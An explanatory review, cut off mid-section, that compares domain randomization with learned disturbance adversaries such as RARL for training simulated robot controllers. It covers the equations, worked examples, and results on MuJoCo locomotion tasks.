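# Learned disturbance adversaries versus domain randomization: what the comparisons show

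## What are the two training methods, and how do they differ?

Domain randomization and adversarial training both use a simulator to prepare a robot's controller for physics that differ from the simulator's. Both use reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. Domain randomization randomly changes the simulator's masses, friction coefficients and similar constants from one trial to the next. In adversarial training, a second network learns to push the simulated robot, distort its commands or alter its physics, and the controller has to learn the task despite this interference.

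Both ideas are older than deep learning. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) traces randomized simulation to the Monte Carlo method, which Metropolis and Ulam published in 1949 and which computes a result from repeated random draws. It credits Jakobi and colleagues, who in 1995 added random noise to the sensors and motors during learning, with arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot. The adversary comes from H-infinity control, a branch of control theory that designs a controller against the worst disturbance within some bound. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) brought that idea to deep networks with a method called RARL.

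### Policies, simulators and return

A control policy is the network that does the task. At every time step it receives the robot's state, typically joint angles and velocities, and outputs an action such as a torque for each motor. The simulator then computes the next state. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that turns up throughout this literature, the state is 11 numbers and the action is 3. A reward function scores each step (for a hopping robot, mostly on forward speed), and the return is the sum of those scores over an episode, meaning one trial from start to finish. In symbols, the expected return of a policy π is

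$$J(\pi,\xi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, $T$ is the length of the episode and γ is a discount, at most 1, that gives later rewards less weight. The symbol ξ stands for the simulator's physical parameters: masses, friction coefficients, motor gains, delays. Ordinary training fixes ξ at its default values. That unperturbed simulator is the nominal environment.

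Ordinary training doesn't reward a policy for coping with any other ξ. A policy that learns to hop with one torso mass times each thrust of the leg for that mass. With a heavier torso, the same torque produces a lower hop, the foot lands early, and the policy reaches a state it rarely met in training. It then chooses a poor action, which leads to an even less familiar state. A shove from outside causes similar problems, because the nominal environment contains no shoves and the policy gets little practice at recovering from them.

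Some mismatch of this kind is unavoidable with real robots. Muratore and colleagues attribute it to physical effects that simulators omit, wrong parameter values, and the simulation of continuous motion in discrete time steps. Simulators often understate friction, for example, so a policy trained on the low value may send a real motor commands too weak to get the robot moving. A policy can also learn a movement that works only because of a flaw in the physics engine. When Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, sent the same target motion to a real robot arm and its simulated copy, the joint movements differed significantly.

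### Domain randomization

Here the designer picks a set of parameters and gives each one a randomization range and a distribution within it. Together these define a distribution $p(\xi)$ over simulators, and the goal becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\pi,\xi)\right]$$

The outer average over ξ is the only change to the ordinary training objective. Each iteration of the training loop draws a set of parameters from $p(\xi)$, runs an episode with those values, and uses the recorded states, actions and rewards to update the policy. *Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots* (2023) notes that existing reinforcement learning algorithms can easily incorporate the draw, since it happens at the start of the episode and leaves the rest of the loop unchanged.

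Peng and colleagues randomized 95 parameters in a task where a seven-jointed arm pushed a puck across a table. The mass of each link ranged from a quarter of its default to four times it, joint damping from 0.2 to 20 times its default, and table height from 0.73 to 0.77 metres. They drew masses, damping, friction and controller gains on a logarithmic scale and the other parameters uniformly. A uniform draw between 0.25 and 4 times the default would exceed the default four times out of five, whereas a logarithmic draw exceeds it half the time.

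Most designers redraw the parameters once per episode. Muratore and colleagues say this convention lacks a rigorous theoretical justification, but redrawing at every step would greatly increase the variance of training and usually require rebuilding the simulation each time. In their example, the side lengths of stacked cubes suddenly change, so the cubes either lose contact or overlap, and correcting this looks like movement that no force caused.

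Many randomization recipes depart from this convention by including random pushes. In *RobustRLlib*, a library and benchmark of robust training methods, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) train a humanoid with randomized friction, link mass and motor delay, plus a 1 metre-per-second shove in a random direction every five seconds. This matters for any comparison with an adversary, because a randomized policy may have had plenty of practice against outside disturbances, though not ones aimed at its weaknesses.

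The policy has to work for every ξ in the range without being given its value. A policy without memory can only learn a compromise across the range. Peng and colleagues used a recurrent network, which has an internal memory, so that the policy could infer from its last few movements whether the puck was heavy or light and adjust.

### Training against a learned adversary

Pinto and colleagues start from the idea that a modelling error acts on the robot like an extra force. For example, if the simulated torso has mass $m$ and the real one is heavier by $\Delta m$, Newton's second law gives $(m+\Delta m)a=F$, or $ma=F-\Delta m\,a$, which describes the simulated torso with one added force. High friction similarly resembles a force at the point of contact that opposes the motion. They hypothesize that a policy able to withstand all disturbances will also withstand changed masses and frictions,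 so the designer need not list every parameter that might be wrong.

The forces come from a second network ν, the learned adversary, which outputs a disturbance $d_t$ at each step. The two networks share one return. The control policy trains to raise it and the adversary trains to lower it:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t,d_t)\right],\qquad \|d_t\|\le\epsilon$$

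Game theorists call this a zero-sum game, because whatever reward the policy receives at a step, the adversary receives its negative. The bound ε is the adversary strength. RARL trains the two networks in turns:

1. Start both networks from random weights.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run a batch of episodes in which both networks act, and update the control policy to raise the return. Repeat for a set number of updates.
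3. Freeze the control policy. Run fresh episodes, and update the adversary to lower the return, again for a set number of updates.
4. Go back to step 2, for as many rounds as the designer allows.

The policy and the adversary take turns training, partly because the policy could memorize an adversary that never changed. Alternating also avoids having to solve the game exactly, which is impractical. In theory the game has an equilibrium at which the order of maximizing and minimizing makes no difference, but the methods Pinto and colleagues review for finding it require computation that grows exponentially with the size of the action space. Alternating updates aim for the equilibrium without computing it, and they aren't guaranteed to reach it.

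RARL limits how strong the adversary can be. With a limit of zero, it is ordinary reinforcement learning. As the limit rises, the policy trains on worse episodes, so the limit plays the same role as the percentile in worst-percentile training. If the limit is too high, the adversary can stop the robot from doing the task at all, and the policy has nothing to learn from.

Chen and colleagues describe classical robust reinforcement learning as a search for the policy with the highest return under the worst dynamics in some set. Domain randomization replaces the worst case with an average. RARL keeps the worst case but uses a network to search for it, and the network may miss it. Domain randomization also draws its disturbances at random, independently of the policy, while the RARL adversary's output depends on the robot's current state and, through training, on where the policy has been failing.

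Papers differ on whether adversarial training counts as domain randomization. Muratore and colleagues class it as one variety, alongside "static" schemes with fixed ranges and "adaptive" schemes that revise the ranges during training. Chen and colleagues list the two as separate methods. The two can be compared only under the narrower definition of randomization, in which the random draws do not respond to the policy.

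### Force, action and parameter adversaries

Learned adversaries come in several designs, and a result for one need not hold for another.

A force adversary applies bounded external forces at every step to parts of the robot's body that the designer chooses. In the original RARL experiments, the adversary applied a two-dimensional force to Hopper's foot, pushed both feet of a two-legged walker, and pushed the torso and both feet of a running robot called HalfCheetah. It received the same state as the control policy and acted at the same moment, so it had no access to the policy's command for that step.

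An action adversary changes the policy's commands before they reach the motors. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, give the example of a car that is commanded to steer at an angle α but steers at α + ε. Some designs replace the command instead of adding to it. This kind of adversary also acts at every step, but in the general formulation of Schott and colleagues its inputs include the command the policy has just chosen, so it can respond to that command. It is simple to build because it only alters a list of numbers on its way into the simulator. For the same reason, its effects are limited to what the motors can do, so it cannot push the torso sideways if no motor could.

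A parameter adversary chooses quantities such as mass or friction. Pinto and colleagues mention one that suddenly changes a friction coefficient or a mass during a run, a "super-power" that simulation makes possible. Other versions set the values once and keep them for the whole episode. Such an adversary cannot react to what the robot does during the episode and can learn only from the returns of earlier ones. It sets the same parameters as domain randomization, at the same times, and differs only in how it chooses the values.

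Other adversaries corrupt the policy's sensor readings. A false reading does harm only if it changes what the policy does next. Because these adversaries don't change the physics, domain randomization of masses and frictions is not the natural method to compare them with.

### What the designer has to set

Neither method removes human judgement. It moves to different places, as the table shows.

| Decision | Domain randomization | Learned adversary |
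|---|---|---|
| What varies | A list of simulator parameters (95 for Peng and colleagues) | The point of attack: particular body parts, the motor commands, or chosen parameters |
| How far | A randomization range for each parameter | Adversary strength: a bound on the force, on the change to a command, or on the parameter values |
| How the values arise | A distribution, often uniform, log-uniform or normal, usually independent for each parameter | The output of a network, whose inputs, size and learning algorithm all need choosing |
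| When they change | Usually once per episode | Every step for forces and actions; per episode or mid-episode for parameters |
| Schedule over training | Fixed ranges, or a rule for revising them | Number of policy updates and of adversary updates in each round |

Domain randomization requires more numbers, one range per parameter, but each has a physical meaning that an engineer can check against a data sheet or a measurement. Adversary strength is often a single number, which is harder to look up because no data sheet gives the amount of force that would represent a simulator's errors. Muratore and colleagues describe balancing the adversary's power as pivotal and sensitive.

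### The base learners

Both methods leave open how the policy's weights should change after each batch of episodes. That is the job of the base learner, the reinforcement learning algorithm underneath. Five recur in the comparisons:

- TRPO (trust region policy optimization) improves the policy in steps that keep the new version statistically close to the old one.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) aims at the same caution more cheaply, by clipping the benefit of moving too far in one update.
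- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) learns a policy whose output has no randomness, together with a critic, a network that estimates the return each action will lead to.
- TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) adds a second critic and trusts the lower of the two estimates, and it updates the policy less often than the critics.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) also has two critics, but its policy is random, and it earns a bonus for staying so.

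TRPO and PPO learn only from episodes that the current policy has just produced. DDPG and SAC store old experience and reuse it, so they usually need fewer simulated steps. Pinto and colleagues built RARL on TRPO, and Peng and colleagues used a recurrent relative of DDPG. Chen and colleagues offer RARL on PPO and TRPO, and domain randomization on PPO and SAC. Comparing RARL on TRPO with randomization on SAC would change both the training method and the learning algorithm, so a difference in score could come from either.

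### Four meanings of "better"

In an invented example, three policies run at normal, low and high friction. Policy A scores 100, 70 and 10, policy B scores 80, 75 and 40, and policy C scores 60, 55 and 55. Policy A has the best nominal return, which is its score in the unperturbed simulator. Policy B has the best mean return, at 65 against 60 for A and about 57 for C. Policy C has the best worst-case return. A paper that reported only one of these measures could accurately call any of the three policies the best, depending on the measure it chose.

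Each training method suits a different measure. Domain randomization maximizes mean performance, so the mean over test conditions drawn from its training ranges is close to its training objective. Adversarial training targets the worst case under the kind of disturbance its adversary applies. Test conditions seldom match either objective exactly. In practice, "worst-case" performance means the lowest score among the conditions tested, and a finer grid of friction values might reveal a lower one. Pinto and colleagues also include a harsher test, in which they freeze the finished policy and train a new adversary against it.

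A method can also be better because it takes less computation to train, but this comparison depends on what is counted. RARL uses separate episodes to update the adversary and the policy, so if both networks get equal numbers of equally large batches, half of the simulation goes to the adversary. Comparing training budgets in time steps therefore requires knowing whether they include that half. Domain randomization needs no second network, but estimating an average over many parameters at once takes many samples, and each time the designer tries new ranges, the extra training run adds to the total computation.

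Training steps and training hours can rank base learning algorithms differently. On a simulated two-legged walker, Chen and colleagues trained plain PPO for two million steps in about 0.8 hours and plain SAC for one million steps in 1.6 hours, so PPO used twice as many steps but took about half the time.

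## Why might a learned adversary beat random sampling, and why might it fail to?

### When the average hides a failure

Domain randomization maximizes average performance, and a policy can have a high average while failing badly in one kind of world. Suppose a simulator draws one of three floors at the start of each episode. Policy A runs fast, and policy B takes short, careful steps.

| | Dry floor (probability 0.45) | Damp floor (0.45) | Ice (0.10) | Mean return | Worst return |
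|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100 | 100 | 10 | 91 | 10 |
| Policy B | 80 | 80 | 70 | 79 | 70 |

Domain randomization favors policy A, which has the higher mean performance across floors. An adversary that chooses the floor will choose ice against either policy, so training against it favors policy B, which performs better on ice.

This result depends on the designer's choice of 0.10 as the probability of ice. If ice has probability $p$, policy A averages $100-90p$ and policy B averages $80-10p$, so plain randomization would produce policy B if the designer put ice in more than a quarter of the episodes. EPOpt, a method by Rajeswaran and colleagues, can also produce policy B. It draws parameters at random but trains only on the worst-scoring fraction of episodes. With that fraction at 10 per cent, A scores 10 and B scores 70. Pinto and colleagues present RARL as a different way of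 reaching those worst episodes, with a learned force instead of a filter on random draws. So randomization with different settings can provide some of what an adversary offers.

### When failures are rare

Random sampling is less likely to produce a failure that requires several parameters to take bad values at once. Suppose a robot falls only if each of $d$ independent parameters lies in the worst tenth of its range. Uniform sampling produces that combination with probability $10^{-d}$, which is one episode in 1,000 for three parameters and one in 100,000 for five. A training run of two million steps contains about 2,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, so it would include the three-parameter combination about twice and probably never the five-parameter one.

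Sampling more episodes produces more failures but doesn't change their weight in the average. With three parameters and one failure per 1,000 episodes, a fall that reduces an episode's return by 1,000 points lowers the mean return by one point. A policy could easily gain more than that by running slightly faster in the other episodes.

A learned adversary can beat random sampling if the return falls gradually as each parameter gets worse. It can then push one parameter in the harmful direction, observe a lower return, and move on to the next without trying every combination. If the return stays flat until all $d$ parameters are bad, the adversary has nothing to learn from and will find the failure no faster than random sampling.

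Whether the failure is worth finding depends on how often it occurs on real robots. If their parameters vary independently, the five-parameter failure is about as rare in reality as in the simulator, and avoiding it isn't worth making the policy slower. But real parameters often go wrong together. A worn robot may have stiff joints and weak motors at once, and independent sampling produces that combination much less often than it occurs in reality.

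### A force in place of a parameter error

The designer may also leave the important parameter off the list altogether. A force adversary is meant to cover that case by imitating the missing error. Take a body that weighs 1 kg in the simulator and 1.5 kg in reality, and push it with 6 N. The real body accelerates at 4 metres per second squared. The simulated one would accelerate at 6, and it matches the real one only if a 2 N force opposes the push. In general, for a push $F$, a simulated mass $m$ and a missing mass $\Delta m$, the opposing force has to be

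$$F\,\frac{\Delta m}{m+\Delta m}$$

An adversary limited to 1 N can't reproduce this error. It can only reduce the simulated body's acceleration to 5 metres per second squared, which is how a 1.2 kg body would respond. For pushes of up to 3 N, the same adversary could match the response of a 1.5 kg body. So a force limit that is high enough for gentle movements can be too low for vigorous ones.

H-infinity control makes the same substitution but attaches a guarantee to it. The engineer treats the real machine as the model plus an unknown disturbance $d$, chooses an output $z$ that should stay small, such as the distance from a target path, and looks for a controller that satisfies

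$$\sum_t \|z_t\|^2 \;\le\; g^2\sum_t\|d_t\|^2$$

for every possible disturbance, starting from rest. The number $g$ is the gain, and a smaller gain means a better controller. The disturbance may depend on what the machine is doing, which is how it can stand in for a wrong mass. If $z$ includes the signals that drive the modelling error, and the error always returns a disturbance smaller than $1/g$ times those signals, the loop between them dies out and the real machine stays stable. For linear systems, engineers can compute the gain. RARL borrows the idea without the guarantee.

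To imitate an error, the adversary's force also has to act in the right place. In the original RARL experiments, the Hopper adversary pushed only on the foot, and basic mechanics gives a rough idea of how well such a push can imitate four common errors.

| Error in the simulator | What would reproduce it | What a capped push on the foot can do |
|---|---|---|
| Torso too light | A force on the torso that grows with its acceleration, plus the missing weight | While the foot is planted, the floor absorbs much of the push and little reaches the torso |
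| Joint damping too low | An opposing torque in every joint, in proportion to that joint's speed | One external force can't set the torque in several joints independently |
| No motor delay | The difference between the delayed torque and the current one, at every motor | It has the same difficulty, and the difference can be as large as the motors' full strength |
| Floor too grippy | A force on the foot that cancels part of the grip | This is the closest match, but the force needed grows with the load on the foot and may exceed the cap |

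A push can also have effects that no wrong parameter value would. Damping acts inside the robot, so it can't change the path of the robot's centre of mass in mid-jump, but an external push can. Training with pushes and training with varied damping therefore expose a policy to different sets of problems, and neither set contains the other.

Action adversaries have similar limits. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) let the control policy issue commands between −1 and 1 and the adversary add up to 0.25 in either direction. They cap the two separately because, if they capped the sum instead, the policy could cancel the adversary by holding its own command at the limit. They point out that such an adversary can't represent large changes in mass or friction, and that this may be holding back adversarial training in their own tests,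 which change both.

### How a policy can cancel a single adversary

Even an adversary that acts in the right place may train a policy that depends on its disturbances. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to walk east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. A deterministic adversary always produces the same wind in the same state, so the robot can learn a matching counter-force. When the wind stops, the robot still applies that force and may fall over.

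Making the adversary's output random doesn't help much. Most continuous-control networks output a bell curve centered on one action. A narrow curve leaves the wind predictable, while a wide one produces gusts that cancel out over time. Neither can produce a strong wind that blows steadily from the north in some episodes and from the south in others.

Some invented scores show what this does to alternating training. Suppose the robot has no wind sensor and can choose among three gaits.

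| Gait | North wind | South wind |
|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 10 | 0 |
| Lean south | 0 | 10 |
| Upright and careful | 6 | 6 |

If the adversary starts with north wind, the best reply is to lean north. The adversary then switches to south wind, the policy leans south, and the cycle repeats. The careful gait has the highest worst-case score, but it is not the best reply to any single wind, so a policy that always adopts the best reply never settles on it. Actual updates are smaller than these full switches, and the policy might settle somewhere in between, but it is not guaranteed to.

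In game theory, a pure strategy is one fixed choice and a mixed strategy is a random draw among several. This game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. It has one in which the adversary tosses a coin for the wind at the start of each episode. Leaning then averages 5, and the careful gait is the best reply at 6. Vinitsky and colleagues write the general problem as a search over distributions of policies and adversaries,

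$$\max_{p}\;\min_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p,\;\nu\sim q}\left[J(\pi,\nu)\right]$$

and argue that most earlier work had replaced it with a search for one policy and one adversary.

Domain randomization handles the wind easily if the designer thought to include it. Drawing the wind's direction at random once per episode is the coin toss that the equilibrium needs. Vinitsky and colleagues get a similar effect with RAP, which trains several adversaries and draws one for each episode. In their tests, returns dropped sharply when policies trained against one adversary faced adversaries from other training runs, but not when the policies had been trained against three. They say they have no theoretical explanation, and they ask whether the benefit would vanish if a single adversary received a random number as an extra input. In the wind example it might, since one network could then produce north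 wind for some numbers and south wind for others.

### The price of guarding against the worst

Policy B in the floor example gives up 12 points of mean return to raise its worst score by 60. Some worst-case training gives up far more. *Revisiting Domain Randomization via Relaxed State-Adversarial Policy Optimization* (Lien, Hsieh and Wang, 2023) gives the example of a four-by-four grid in which an agent should take the shortest path to a goal. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 10 for a trap. The adversary changes the learning rule so that, after each move, it uses the value of the worst cell next to the one the agent reached, instead of the value of the reached cell itself.

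Suppose an agent two cells from the goal moves next to it. The update uses the value of some other neighbour of that new cell, because one always has a lower value. With a discount of 0.99, successive updates value the move at −1, −1.99 and −2.97. The goal never affects the values of cells beyond those beside it. If the pattern continued, the move's value would fall below −10, the penalty for the trap, at the eleventh update. In Lien and colleagues' example, the agent heads for the trap after twelve updates.

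The example shows that worst-case training can produce a policy that fails even in the nominal environment. However, an adversary that can shift an agent by a whole cell on a four-by-four grid is very strong, and the failure depends partly on this learning rule. A force adversary with a sensible cap wouldn't necessarily cause the same failure.

### A bridge between the average and the worst case

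Lien and colleagues respond by mixing the two. Let $T_0$ be the nominal transitions, meaning the simulator's rule for the next state, and let $T_\epsilon$ be the same rule followed by a shift to the lowest-value state within distance $\epsilon$. Their relaxed adversary uses

$$T_\alpha=\alpha\,T_0+(1-\alpha)\,T_\epsilon,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

At α = 1 there is no adversary, and at α = 0 the adversary acts at every step.

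A lemma connects this to domain randomization. For any distribution over adversaries whose reach is between zero and $\epsilon$, some α gives the same return under $T_\alpha$ as the average return over that distribution. This is because the average must lie between the nominal return and the worst-case return, and the return under $T_\alpha$ changes continuously from one to the other as α varies, so it must equal the average at some α.

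Lien and colleagues read this as making domain randomization equivalent to training against a relaxed adversary, but the proof only matches the average return of one fixed policy. If a policy's return is 100 nominally, 40 in the worst case and 85 on average, some α yields 85, but another policy may need a different α to match its own average. Training at a fixed α is therefore not the same as maximizing the average. The distribution in the lemma also covers what an adversary can reach, whereas ordinary domain randomization draws masses and frictions regardless of whether they hurt the policy.

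A further theorem gives a lower limit on the worst-case return: the return under $T_\alpha$ minus some penalties. It assumes that the state moves by at most δ in one step, that the reward changes by at most $L_r$ per unit of distance between states, and it charges a penalty for large policy updates. One of the penalties is

$$\frac{4\gamma(\epsilon+\delta)L_r\,\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

With the common discount γ = 0.99, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^3$ is a million. If $(\epsilon+\delta)L_r$ is only 0.01 and α is 0.5, the penalty is 19,800. A robot that earns at most 5 points per step can't collect more than 500 in discounted return, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful at such settings. It still gives a reason to expect the mixed objective to help the worst case.

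Lien and colleagues' experiments bear more directly on errors that the designer left off the list. They compared their method with MRPO, a form of domain randomization that also accounts for worst-case performance. MRPO trained with mass and friction between 0.8 and 1.2 times their defaults, while the tests changed body size and gravity by factors between 0.6 and 1.4. The relaxed adversary scored higher. Since MRPO had trained on the wrong parameters and on narrower ranges, the result favours an adversary when the designer's list is bad, but it doesn't show how the two compare when the list is good.

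### What linear systems show

Control theorists can compare averaging with worst-case design exactly if the system is simple enough. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, study systems of the form

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,\qquad u_t=Kx_t$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the control and $w$ random noise. The cost is quadratic: it adds up the squares of the state and the control, with weights. The engineer doesn't know $A$ and $B$, so she runs $N$ experiments on the real system, estimates both matrices, and draws an ellipsoid around the estimate that very probably contains the truth. Fujinami and colleagues then compare three ways of choosing $K$.

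| Design | Controller it selects | Excess cost when $N$ is large | Experiments needed before the bound applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | The best one for the estimate, as if it were exact | $\mathrm{tr}(HF^{-1})/N$ | Grows as $\lVert P\rVert^{10}$ |
| Domain randomization | The lowest average cost over the ellipsoid | $\mathrm{tr}(HF^{-1})/N$ | Grows as $\lVert P\rVert^{11}$, times a power of the size of $B$ |
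| Robust control | The smallest worst-case shortfall over the ellipsoid | $d\,\lVert HF^{-1}\rVert/N$ | Grows as the larger of $\lVert P\rVert^{4}$ and $1/r^2$ |

The table leaves out constants and terms that all three share. $F$ measures how much an experiment reveals about each parameter, $H$ measures how much an error in each parameter worsens performance, and $d$ is the number of unknown parameters. The size of $P$ reflects how hard the true system is to control, and $r$ measures how far the parameters can vary while one controller still works.

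The trace, tr, adds up the contributions of all the parameters, while the robust bound multiplies the largest contribution by the number of parameters. For example, if $HF^{-1}$ is diagonal with one entry of 10 and nine of 0.1, the trace is 10.9 and the robust bound's value is 100. So with plenty of data, averaging over the ellipsoid has the better bound, and it matches the best rate any method can achieve.

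With little data, robust control has the advantage. In one example, the state grows by 5 per cent per step without control ($A=1.05$), but the estimate is 1.01. The controller designed for 1.01 is too weak, and the state of the real system grows without limit. Robust control over any interval between 0.3 and 1.8 that contains the true value gives a controller that stabilizes the system. In simulations of a three-dimensional system across 500 random seeds, both robust control and domain randomization stabilized the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence did, and domain randomization then improved faster than robust control. The proofs don't explain why domain randomization did well with little data, since its requirement in the table is the most demanding of the three.

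These results apply only partly to simulated robots. Fujinami and colleagues prove upper bounds but only conjecture that robust control is actually slower. They also assume that the true system is linear and belongs to the model class, so the unmodeled effects that motivate RARL don't arise. They compute their robust controller exactly, whereas a trained network may miss the worst case.

Two further differences affect what randomization can guarantee. First, the ellipsoid in their setting shrinks as data accumulate. For a general sampling distribution, their bound includes a term that grows with the distribution's spread and doesn't fall with $N$, so it would persist for hand-set ranges that never shrink. Second, an unstable linear system has infinite cost. If a controller fails on any part of the ellipsoid that has non-zero probability, its average cost is infinite too, so minimizing the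 average rules out failures like policy A's on ice. A simulated robot that falls over loses only a finite number of points, which good scores elsewhere can offset.

Even for linear systems, it takes work to prove that a method finds the controller with the best average performance. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) shows that gradient descent can reach the optimum for a finite sample of systems. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) still says that domain randomization lacks the stability and convergence guarantees control engineers expect, and proposes an algorithm that supplies some of them. Neither randomization nor a learned adversary has such guarantees for deep networks on walking robots.

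### What memory changes

All of these comparisons assume that the policy must respond to a given state in the same way in every world. A policy with memory, like the recurrent network that Peng and colleagues used, can adjust its response to the world it is in. In the floor example, a policy that recognized ice within a few steps could behave like A on the ordinary floors and like B on ice. Ignoring any points lost before it recognized the floor, it would average 97, which is higher than A's mean, and its worst score would be 70, the same as B's.

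Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) formalize this in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*. They model drawing hidden parameters at the start of each episode as a latent Markov decision process, and define its best policy over whole histories of states and actions. They also summarize a 2022 analysis by Xiaoyu Chen and colleagues of how far such a policy can fall short of the best policy for the real system. For $M$ clearly distinguishable simulators and episodes of $H$ steps, the shortfall grows no faster than $M^3\log(MH)$. This bound grows slowly with episode length but quickly with the number of simulators. For ten simulators and 1,000 steps it is about 9,200 before constants, which is more than the 1,000 points any policy could lose if each step is worth at most 1 point.

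A controller may even need memory to do a task at all. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, consider the system $x_{t+1}=ax_t+u_t$, where $a$ is either 1.1 or −1.1. A memoryless controller $u_t=kx_t$ is stable only if $a+k$ lies between −1 and 1. This requires $k$ below −0.1 when $a$ is 1.1 and above 0.1 when $a$ is −1.1, so no single $k$ works for both. The controller $u_t=-0.21\,x_{t-1}$, which uses the previous state, stabilizes both systems. Without control, the state is multiplied by $a^2=1.21$ over two steps for either value of $a$, so a correction based on the earlier state has the right sign in both cases.

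Fujinami and colleagues also test an upright pendulum whose mass and length vary tenfold. Over ten sampled pendulums, the control cost began to fall substantially only when the controller could use the five most recent states. In another example, the direction in which the control acts is unknown, and no linear controller works, with or without memory. A nonlinear policy could apply a push, measure which way the state moved, and choose its next action accordingly. Control engineers call this dual control, because each action both steers the system and tests it. The general problem is intractable, but a recurrent network trained on randomized parameters is one way to approximate a solution.

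Training doesn't always make good use of a controller's memory. On a harder version of the two-valued system, a simple controller that weighted the last five states reached a cost of 5.1. A more flexible controller with its own internal state only got down to 21.8, and its training was unstable.

Memory should help a policy more with fixed hidden parameters than with a force adversary. A mass drawn at the start of an episode stays the same throughout, so whatever the policy infers in the first second remains useful. A force adversary can change its push at every step, so past pushes help predict future ones only to the extent that they follow a pattern. Vinitsky and colleagues gave their policies no memory beyond the previous action, so their comparison does not capture this advantage of randomization.

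## How does a single learned adversary compare with randomization on simulated locomotion?

Most comparisons of the two methods use a few robots simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine. Nearly all of these robots are rewarded mainly for moving forward, and the tests change their mass or the friction of the surfaces they touch. Pinto and colleagues established this setup in 2017 with the first RARL experiments, but they did not test domain randomization.

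### The original RARL experiments

Pinto and colleagues trained policies for five tasks and chose by hand where the adversary could push in each one. The baseline was plain TRPO. The table gives the score of the best policy from each method in the nominal environment, without an adversary.

| Task | Robot | Where the adversary pushes | Best TRPO policy | Best RARL policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | A pole balanced on a moving cart | Center of the pole | 1,000 | 1,000 |
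| HalfCheetah | A two-legged runner | Torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | Three links in a thick fluid | Center of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | A one-legged hopper | Foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d | A two-legged walker | Both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

RARL's best policy scored 7 per cent higher than the baseline's on HalfCheetah and 8 per cent higher on Walker2d, but about 1 per cent lower on Swimmer and Hopper. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random seeds. Averaged over those seeds, RARL scored higher on all four of the harder tasks, and its Hopper results varied much less from seed to seed. Since the best Hopper policies were nearly equal, RARL's advantage there must have come from fewer bad training runs. Fewer bad runs are useful, but these tests didn't change the physics, so they don't show robustness to different physics.

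"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) tests robustness by training policies at the default masses and then changing the mass of the pendulum or of the robot's torso. It also varies friction for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and varies mass and friction together for Hopper and HalfCheetah. It leaves out Swimmer because these changes barely affect that task. The results appear as graphs, without a table of scores. RARL's policies kept more of their reward than the baseline's at most of the values tested. They also did better against a new adversary trained to defeat the finished policy.

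The learned pushes made physical sense. When the pole was already tilting, the adversary pushed it further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to stay underneath. With Hopper, it pushed horizontally while the foot was in the air and upward once the foot had landed, which reduced friction. This resembles a slippery floor, which gives some support to the idea that forces can stand in for friction errors.

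All of these experiments compare RARL with a policy trained without disturbances. Pinto and colleagues discuss EPOpt, which trains on the worst of its random draws, and argue for a learned adversary over a random or fixed one, but they tested none of these alternatives. Their results show that training with a force adversary can be better than no robustness training, but not whether it is better than randomizing mass and friction, which should also help when mass and friction change.

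An independent reproduction has the same gap. Virji, Alhosh and Lo, in a short undated paper on a personal website, tested RARL with TD3 and PPO on three of the five tasks, with five runs each. With TD3, RARL raised the nominal score from 4,564 to 5,122 on HalfCheetah and from 3,262 to 3,436 on Hopper, and its policies performed better when masses were changed. With PPO on HalfCheetah, the baseline scored only 668 and RARL 686, though other researchers' plain PPO policies have scored above 5,000 on this robot. Virji, Alhosh and Lo attribute the irregular PPO results to insufficient tuning. The TD3 runs are modest evidence that RARL's gains over no disturbance don't depend on TRPO.

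### A direct comparison on three robots

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the missing comparison in 2020. They trained PPO policies for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, a four-legged robot, in five ways: with no disturbance, with one action adversary, with populations of three and five such adversaries, and with domain randomization. Each method trained for 700 iterations of 100,000 steps, or 70 million steps in total. The policy and its adversaries learned from the same episodes, whereas RARL uses some of its simulation to train only the adversary. But each adversary in a population of three learned from only about a third of the episodes.

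Each test condition multiplies the torso's mass by one factor and the friction of every surface by another. For Hopper, both factors lie between 0.7 and 1.3. For HalfCheetah and Ant, the mass factor lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and the friction factor between 0.1 and 0.9. The validation set is a grid of these values.

Training scores are a poor basis for choosing an adversarial method's hyperparameters, because a high score may come from a strong policy or from a weak adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore chose the hyperparameters with the best mean score on a set of validation tasks. They tried up to two learning rates and three values of a second PPO hyperparameter, using a single seed. They then trained each method with ten seeds, including the one used for tuning.

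The final test used eight held-out conditions per robot, in which some surfaces had the highest friction in the range and the rest had the lowest. In one Hopper condition, for example, the friction factor was 1.3 for the torso and lower leg and 0.7 for the floor, thigh and foot.

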